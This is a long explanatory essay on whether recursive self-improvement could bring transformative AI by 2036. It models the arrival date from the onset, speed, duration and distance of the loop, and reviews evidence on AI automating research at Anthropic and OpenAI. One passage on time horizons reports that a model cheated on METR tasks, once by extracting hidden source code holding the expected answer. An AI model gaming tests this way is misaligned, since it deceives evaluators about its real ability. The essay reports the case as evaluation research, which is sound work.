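# Short timelines to transformative AI through recursive self-improvement: speed, duration, onset and distance

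## The argument and its four questions

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence able to change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival range from a few years away to well past mid-century. Much of the case for short timelines rests on the argument that once AI systems do most AI research, they will improve their successors fast enough to bring TAI within ten years. *Pathways to Short TAI Timelines*, Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2025 report for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks that argument into four questions whose answers together imply an arrival date: how fast capabilities would grow, how long the growth would last, when it would begin, and how far off TAI would be at that point.

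### Terms

Qureshi defines TAI broadly, to include artificial general intelligence, human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, so two people who both predict TAI by 2035 may have quite different machines in mind. For her, TAI arrives when the first such system exists in a laboratory, and she leaves aside how long businesses and governments then take to adopt it. She counts a timeline as short if TAI arrives within ten years, which in her report means by 2035. A decade starting now, in late 2026, runs to the end of 2036.

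Recursive improvement is any feedback loop that repeatedly improves the ability to improve AI. Qureshi distinguishes direct from indirect recursive improvement. In the direct kind, AI systems do AI research, and each generation is better at it than the last. The indirect kind runs through society, as when revenue from AI pays for more chips. She thinks the direct kind would probably stall without the indirect kind.

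The direct kind requires each gain to make the next generation of AI a better researcher, so it isn't enough for AI to be useful to AI researchers. In *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball of OpenAI rightly says that the field has long used AI to improve AI. Qureshi does not count AI systems that only generate training data for other systems, though she grants that they could set off a weaker and more restricted version of the same dynamic.

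### The loop, step by step

Qureshi's main line of argument for direct recursive improvement goes like this:

1. A developer builds an automated researcher, meaning an AI system that can do all or nearly all of the work of a human AI researcher or engineer, with very little supervision.
2. The developer runs a large number of copies in parallel, and the hours of skilled work going into AI research rise steeply.
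3. That workforce builds a second generation of systems, which is better at AI research than the first.
4. The developer sets the second generation to work on a third, and the cycle repeats.

Definitions of the system in step 1 vary. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, requires the system to fully automate every task in AI research and development, so that it could stand in for any remote worker in the field. Automating "nearly all" tasks is a lower bar, and the difference matters because the few tasks left to people can hold up all the others.

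Step 2 relies on the fact that copying a trained model costs almost nothing compared with training it, although each running copy still needs chips. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI governance institute GovAI, puts today's frontier research workforce in the thousands and suggests that automation could add the equivalent of millions. It describes the result as years of progress compressed into months or less.

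The four steps alone do not establish that last claim. AI research needs chips as well as labour, so a million extra researchers who have to queue for the same chips to test their ideas will not produce a proportional amount of progress. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the one before. The loop could therefore exist but run slowly. GovAI thinks "preliminary evidence" favours a feedback strong enough to overcome such frictions, which is a much weaker claim than that the loop must run fast once it exists.

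The usual name for this process is recursive self-improvement, and the word "self" causes some confusion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the self is. In Qureshi's version, one set of systems builds a later set, rather than a single machine rewriting itself, and a company supplies the chips and the money. People may also stay involved for some time. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic still use their own models mostly as assistants, rather than having them do research fully autonomously.

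### Good's version of 1965

The idea of recursive self-improvement is much older than today's AI systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965), a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them, and declined to guess what principles they would use. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

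Nobody built such a machine by Good's date, which counts against the date but not against his conditional claim that the explosion follows once the machine exists. That claim is still less useful to a forecaster than it looks. A machine that far surpasses every human at everything would be transformative before it designed a successor, so Good's version leaves no distance to cover between the start of the loop and TAI. The present-day argument starts the loop at a lower level of capability, with systems roughly as good as human researchers in one field. This makes an early start easier to believe in, but it opens a gap between that start and TAI. AI laboratories now discuss recursive self-improvement themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats systems that can fully build their own successors as a development to prepare for.

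### Four questions

Qureshi assumes beforehand that the AI field will eventually reach the level of capability at which direct recursive improvement can begin. With that granted, she asks:

- How fast is the growth in capabilities that the feedback loops produce, and what shape does its trajectory have?
- How long does the period of direct recursive improvement last?
- When does it begin?
- How far away is TAI when it begins?

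The assumption favors the proponent in one respect, since it rules out the view that AI will never do research well enough to start the loop. It leaves the timing open, because "eventually" could mean 2027 or 2090. A reader who rejects the assumption can answer "never" to the third question and stop there.

None of the four answers alone determines whether timelines are short. Even if TAI is a long way off when the loop begins, it can still arrive soon if growth is fast and lasts long enough. A modest speed-up may be enough if the remaining distance is small. The four answers therefore have to be combined in one calculation.

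### One test

Measure distance in years of progress at the ordinary pace, that is, the pace AI research keeps when the loop is not running. Speed is then a multiple of that pace, duration is the length of the fast period in years, and the arrival date follows:

arrival = onset + duration + (distance − speed × duration)

The term in brackets is the distance left when the loop ends, which AI must then cover at the ordinary pace. If that term is zero or less, TAI arrives while the loop is still running, at onset + distance ÷ speed. A short timeline requires TAI to arrive by the end of 2036.

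As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the loop begins in mid-2028, when TAI is ten years away at today's pace, and makes progress three times as fast for two years. By mid-2030, the loop would have produced six years' worth of progress. The remaining four years' worth would come at today's pace, so TAI would arrive in mid-2034, two and a half years inside the limit for a short timeline. Without the loop, TAI would arrive in mid-2038, and the timeline would not be short.

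Each year at triple pace saves two years, so the loop in the example saves four. The saving is (speed − 1) × duration, as long as the loop ends before TAI arrives. A proponent can also reach four years by assuming five times the ordinary pace for one year, or twice the pace for four years.

The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that speed is constant. Many proponents expect progress to keep accelerating and many sceptics expect it to slow, but in either case the average speed over the fast period can be used instead. The second is that progress returns to its ordinary pace when the loop ends. This assumption is more likely to mislead, because if a shortage of chips or electricity ends the loop, it may also slow ordinary progress. At half the ordinary pace, the last four years' worth of progress would take eight years, and TAI would arrive in mid-2038, the same date as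 without the loop.

### Units for distance and speed

"Ten years at today's pace" is a convenient unit, but somebody has to measure the pace. Four measures come up repeatedly.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when the computing needed halves. Effective compute is training compute (the computing used to train a model) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses four times the training compute with methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Automated researchers would affect algorithmic efficiency first, because they can look for better methods immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

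A distance in effective compute is easy to convert into years. For example, twenty doublings at two a year take ten years. It is harder to know how many doublings TAI requires. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project traces how forecasters have tried to estimate this. Hans Moravec worked from the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, so his method does not establish the requirement very precisely. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the compute it would take to train a brain, converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of extra training compute, and reached a median of 2050. Later models by Tom Davidson and the research institute Epoch AI kept her way of estimating the requirement and added the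 effect of automating AI research.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known series. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's values as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test suite. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate. METR initially measured the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

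These are benchmark tasks, which are specified in advance and which a program can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons on real research work are far shorter, and that the gap between them and the forecasts has been widening. His evidence is data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. If he is right, forecasters who use the benchmark series to estimate the distance to TAI will underestimate it.

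The fourth measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The index shares the benchmarks' bias towards tasks that are easy to check, but it puts all models on one scale, which lets researchers compare the rate of progress in different periods.

A recent comparison of this kind has made "today's pace" harder to use. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and, according to Infobae, concluded that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is loose (METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times), it covers one company, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Even so, a forecaster now has to say which period's pace is the baseline. Suppose the ten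 years in the example were measured at the 2024–25 pace, and today's pace is double that. The distance is then five years at today's pace, progress at triple speed covers it in twenty months, and TAI arrives in early 2030 instead of mid-2034.

METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, so today's pace may already include an early contribution from the loop. Anyone who treats today's pace as the ordinary pace assumes that this contribution will continue after the fast period ends.

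### Why the order matters

The four answers depend on one another. An earlier onset means a longer distance, because AI has had less time to improve before the loop begins. If the onset in the example moves a year earlier, to mid-2027, the distance grows from ten years to eleven. Two years at triple pace cover six of those years, the remaining five pass at the normal pace, and TAI still arrives in mid-2034.

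An earlier onset does bring TAI forward if the loop ends on a fixed date rather than after a fixed time. If a chip shortage stops the loop in mid-2030, regardless of when it began, the earlier onset gives three fast years. Those cover nine of the eleven years of progress needed, and TAI arrives in mid-2032.

The test for onset also affects the speed. Under a loose test, the loop begins when AI gives researchers substantial help, so onset comes early, the distance is long and the first speed-up is small. Under a strict test, the loop begins only with full automation, so onset comes later, the distance is shorter and the first speed-up is larger. A forecaster can easily take the date from the loose test and the speed-up from the strict one, which makes the forecast too early.

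Qureshi begins with speed and duration, where she finds the most interesting debate. For someone who wants a date, it is easier to start with onset, since the other three answers all refer to it. Next comes distance, which is measured from the AI systems that exist at onset, and then speed, which depends on what those systems can do. Duration comes last, because by then it is clear how long the loop must run for the forecast to hold. In the example, the loop would have to run for three years and four months to reach TAI on its own, but nine months would be enough for TAI to arrive by the end of 2036.

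## Onset: deciding what counts as the start, and whether it has happened

The worked example above put the start of the loop in mid-2028 and left open what would have to be true on that date. Writers on recursive improvement use at least five different tests for whether the loop has started. It began years ago by the loosest test and has not yet begun by the strictest.

### Tests for a start

The weakest test, which excludes almost nothing, is whether AI speeds up AI research by any amount. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that some people use the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever a technology contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost any technology in human history. A threshold makes the test usable. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, at which a year of research yields what two years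 would have yielded without AI. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's public position in August 2026 was that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

Onset could also be defined by how much of the work AI does. Epoch AI has listed the tasks that make up AI research and development, with a scale of automation that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Most of the work at Anthropic now falls into AL3 and AL4, which Raj defines in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. Onset could then be the date at which AI leads some stated share of the research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar threshold in *Artificial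 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research institute RAND. They advise decision-makers to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, but they do not claim that the loop starts there.

Cunningham and colleagues define a stricter condition, "R&D automatability", as the point when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements that at least match those of human researchers at equal cost. The definition includes cost because the argument for a fast loop depends on running many copies, which a developer can't do if each copy costs more than the person it replaces. The condition concerns only ability, so it could be met even at a company that kept its human researchers because of regulation or slow-changing habits.

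Full automation is a stricter test, since it requires AI to actually be doing all of the research. Forethought starts its analysis of a software intelligence explosion from this point. Anthropic likewise reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. By this test, a company whose staff still choose the research directions has not started the loop, however fast its models are improving.

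The remaining test concerns the pace of progress, not who does the work. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation does not guarantee this, since improvements may get harder to find, and it isn't strictly necessary either. Under this definition human labour has to stop growing but can stay above zero, so a partly automated laboratory could in principle qualify if its models' usefulness for research were rising steeply enough.

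The choice of test moves the date of onset by three years or more:

| The loop has begun when | Who uses the test | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research at all | People who use the loose definition that Cunningham and colleagues criticise | 2025 at the latest |
| AI doubles the pace of research | Anthropic | Close in October 2026, at one company |
| AI leads more than half of the research under supervision | Sarma and colleagues, roughly, as a trigger for rethinking | Early 2027 at Anthropic, if its recent trend continues |
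| AI could do all the research at equal cost | Cunningham and colleagues | Not yet |
| AI does all the research | Forethought, Anthropic | Not yet |
| Progress accelerates with no growth in outside inputs | Cunningham and colleagues | Probably not yet |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date for an automated AI researcher, which offers a rough idea of when the stricter tests might be met. That system would still work under human supervision, so a strict reader would expect full automation later.

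A mismatch between tests can shift a forecast by months, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in October 2026 TAI is ten years away at the ordinary pace of research, that AI assistance doubles that pace until March 2028, and that full automation then raises it to five times the ordinary pace. The assisted period covers almost three of the ten years of progress. The other seven take about seventeen months, so TAI arrives in August 2029. A forecaster who combines the early onset with the later speed predicts October 2028, ten months too early.

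Full automation is usually the better starting point for forecasting an arrival date. Forethought's estimates of the loop's speed begin there, and any earlier speed-up shortens the remaining distance. The looser tests are more useful as warnings, because full automation may leave little time to react.

### How much of the work AI does

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure themselves.

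By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. People probably type less of the code than the 80% figure implies, because the attribution misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generates. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code.

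Code is only one part of research, so in September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Globaia, which charts trends in AI, the company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and used Epoch's scale to rate how much of each kind Claude did each month. Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. In August, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

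Claude also made the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff and found exact agreement 59% of the time and agreement within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so Claude's ratings are no more erratic than the staff's, but the boundaries between levels are unclear. Almost all the work is now rated AL3 or AL4, so an error of one level can move a task into or out of the 26%. The 26% figure is therefore less reliable than the rise from under 1% in February, which is too steep to be mostly noise, provided that Anthropic applied the scale in the same way throughout.

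Epoch's ratings of 62 research tasks, which it calls best guesses, give a better idea of what people still do. By these ratings, AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still decide what a laboratory works on, how it allocates computing and what it releases, with AI helping them think.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This ratio counts all running time, including hours spent on dead ends.

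OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the latest six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Those tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition of an intern. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's claim, which allows for human direction, but these agents are a long way from doing the research alone.

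Naam, whose criticism of benchmark time horizons came up earlier, reads OpenAI's chart of success on these tasks as flat. OpenAI describes a general increase between January and July across several levels of difficulty. The chart is hard to use as evidence for either reading. A task may count as a success even if a person stepped in to rescue it, which makes the agents look more capable than they are. Researchers may also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

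Cost is another obstacle to passing the equal-cost test. By August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference (the running of trained models) a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, this comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but they are still on the scale of a salary, and the agents need supervision.

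### Why more code need not mean faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Even eight times as much good code would not make research eight times faster.

Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The coding half shrinks to a sixteenth of the original time, the other half stays as it was, and the work as a whole goes about 1.8 times faster. With instant coding it would go twice as fast and no faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is

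1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and it says computing power is another limit. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025. The company also gained much more computing power over that period, so the agents don't account for all of the increase.

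When coding takes less effort, engineers take on jobs they would otherwise have left undone, and this extra work is often worth less per hour than the work people did before. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude. The fixes have some value, but counting them as four years of saved research time would be a mistake.

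Anthropic replies to this sort of objection that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI can speed up nearly all of the work, and *p* in the formula is close to one. The company has evidence that Claude is good at such work. It tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

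In that test, however, people set the goal and the score in advance. Anthropic also tried to measure judgement, using 129 moments in real sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed its models the work up to each of these moments and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Mythos Preview's suggestion won 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

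Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

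In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and developers have released stronger models since the study came out in July. Still, agents do very well when a score measures their progress, and so far much less well when someone has to judge whether a finding is worth having. Choosing research directions requires that kind of judgment.

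### What researchers believe they have gained

One could ask researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the results of informal polls and interviews that METR drew on this autumn. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months before with Claude Mythos 5. Respondents to METR's own 2026 survey gave lower estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times.

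Nothing suggests that Anthropic's research as a whole is going 12 times faster, which would mean making a year's worth of progress every month. Amdahl's law partly explains the gap between that and people's answers, since they answer for their own tasks and not for the company's whole research process. People are also poor judges of how much faster their own tasks are going.

The best evidence of this is a randomised trial that METR published in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in codebases they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

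The slowdown is out of date. METR started a follow-up later in 2025 with newer tools, and developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. This probably understates the gain, because 30% to 50% of the developers told METR they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Randomised trials are therefore becoming harder to run just as self-reported gains are rising. The original trial's finding that developers misjudge AI's effect on their speed still holds. They were wrong by about 40 percentage points on tasks they had just finished, and wrong about the direction of the effect.

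The same problem affects the laboratories' surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the company had framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Anthropic accepts some of this and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. Better questions may not solve a further problem, which is that a researcher who has not worked without AI for a year has to guess what a year without it would be like now.

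### Whether the models are improving faster

A better check is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster than before. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the previous section's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

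METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR includes models from all developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, some of its recent growth was catching up, and 1.4 is more accurate. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, those models' scores were inflated, and 1.4 is too low. METR does not settle which explanation is right. For now, 1.4 is probably the better figure for generalising from Anthropic to the whole field.

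Faster improvement need not be due to AI. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by scaling training compute faster than before, but it thinks causes besides AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project combines the doubled pace with METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, and gets a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. By METR's central estimates, then, Anthropic's pace has doubled, but AI alone would have slightly less than doubled it.

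Anthropic's position is similar. In September it again reported no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the testing report that accompanies the model's release). The private version of the August risk report, which METR was allowed to read, had a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

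METR objects mainly to how Anthropic presented these numbers. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

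According to thezvi, METR's staff did not expect to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well short of a doubling. These expectations make it less likely that the evaluators saw what they hoped to see, but outsiders still cannot check the result because of the redactions.

Publicly released models show less sign of acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, with no acceleration in late 2025. Some of the difference arises because Anthropic's figures include unreleased models. Progress on the index may now be speeding up, however. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and a rise of 14 points a year from there leads to about 167 in November 2026. Globaia's chart of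 the same index has Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 this month, half a year ahead of that trend. But this is a single model, and scores on the index can shift by a few points whenever Epoch refits it.

A measured speed-up, even one due to AI, does not show that there is a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Writers at the publication Scheme, whom Globaia cites, point out that a one-time jump fits METR's data just as well. In that case, agents became good enough to take over a large block of engineering work, and the pace doubled and will stay there. In a rough calibration from September, Cunningham and colleagues also estimated that the feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they thought it was growing.

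METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers describe "signs of life". So no company has yet met the equal-cost or full-automation tests, including the one outsiders have examined most closely. If the pace is still about double at the end of 2027, the doubling was probably a one-time jump. If the pace climbs again while computing grows no faster than before, the self-improvement loop has probably begun.

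## Onset: forecasting the date

No company's AI can yet do all of the company's research, so any date for the strict tests has to come from projecting a trend. The most common trend to project is the time horizon. METR has years of data on it, and it is measured in human working time, so it is easy to compare with a researcher's job.

### From 16 hours to a work-year

To measure a horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has a model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The horizon is therefore in human working time, not the model's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models usually finish several times faster than people.

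To get a forecast, one chooses a task length that would stand for an automated researcher and counts the doublings needed to reach it:

date = date of measurement + doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ measured horizon)

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more at 50% success and about 3.1 hours at 80%. Suppose that an AI counts as an automated researcher once it can complete tasks that take a person a work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times 16 hours, so the 50% horizon would have to double about seven more times. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Anthropic now uses a doubling time of four months. Seven doublings would take until mid-2028 at four months each, or until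 spring 2030 at seven months each. The 80% horizon would need a little over nine doublings, which would take until spring 2029 or summer 2031.

The same sum with a shorter and a longer requirement gives:

| Required horizon | 50% success, doubling every 4 months | 50%, every 7 months | 80%, every 4 months | 80%, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 | Early 2028 | Summer 2029 |
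| One work-year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2029 | Summer 2031 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | Summer 2029 | Spring 2032 | Mid-2030 | Summer 2033 |

The forecast date for a work-year horizon depends most on the doubling time. Increasing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date by 21 months at 50% success and 28 months at 80%. Changing the success rate shifts the date by between nine and seventeen months. At a four-month doubling time, the required horizon would have to grow nearly fortyfold to add 21 months. The starting horizon matters least. If Mythos Preview's true horizon at 50% was 32 hours, the dates in the 50% columns would be one doubling time earlier.

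There is a reasonable case for the four-month figure. A researcher at a leading AI company made it in an interview for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researcher said that the older data are less reliable, because it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks, and that the curve is cleaner from 2024 onwards. Later results support that view. Doubling every four months from GPT-5's three hours would have reached about ten hours by March 2026, and Mythos Preview was already at 16 or more. Mythos Preview is only one model, though, and the AI Futures Project considers it above Anthropic's long-term trend.

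### Where the measurement runs out

METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used for Mythos Preview. The tasks behind its original trend ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Forecasting a time horizon of one work-year therefore requires extrapolating seven doublings beyond the data.

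Even below that limit, the scores are getting harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and scores such attempts.

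*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tests that METR released in November. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The longer tasks fix the problem of the 16-hour ceiling, but forecasters still have to work out how to combine a long horizon in coding with a short one in judgement.

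METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The date of full automation depends on the weakest necessary skill, so a forecast based on software tasks gives something closer to the earliest possible onset than to the most likely one.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

The people who set METR's task times have about five years' experience on average but no background in the particular project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites estimates that they could be as much as ten times faster. In that case, 2,000 hours on METR's scale might be only 200 hours of an insider's work, and reaching an insider's work-year would take about three more doublings, or about thirteen months at the faster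 rate.

A separate problem is that benchmark tasks are neatly specified. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In Naam's company data, AI at Google completes real tasks of about nine minutes 80% of the time. For OpenAI he gets 16 minutes, after a generous adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert capability scores into METR horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

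Starting from OpenAI's 16-minute horizon in October 2026, reaching a work-year would take almost thirteen doublings. It would happen in early 2031 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in spring 2034 if it doubled every seven months. Naam thinks even this pace is too fast, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

His figures are a good reason to distrust the early dates, but they probably exaggerate the delay. A model that fails one in five nine-minute tasks may be failing because the requests were vague, which a researcher can often fix by adding a sentence. Such failures have little to do with task length, so counting doublings from nine or 16 minutes may be the wrong calculation. A forecaster who starts from 16 minutes should also use a lower requirement if it was set at a work-year of benchmark tasks partly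 to allow for the messiness of real work. Otherwise the forecast allows for that messiness twice.

A 50% horizon can also hide failures that retrying won't fix. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that runs a thousand copies can discard the failures on tasks with mixed results, provided it can recognise a success, but extra copies don't help with tasks that every copy fails.

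### How long is long enough?

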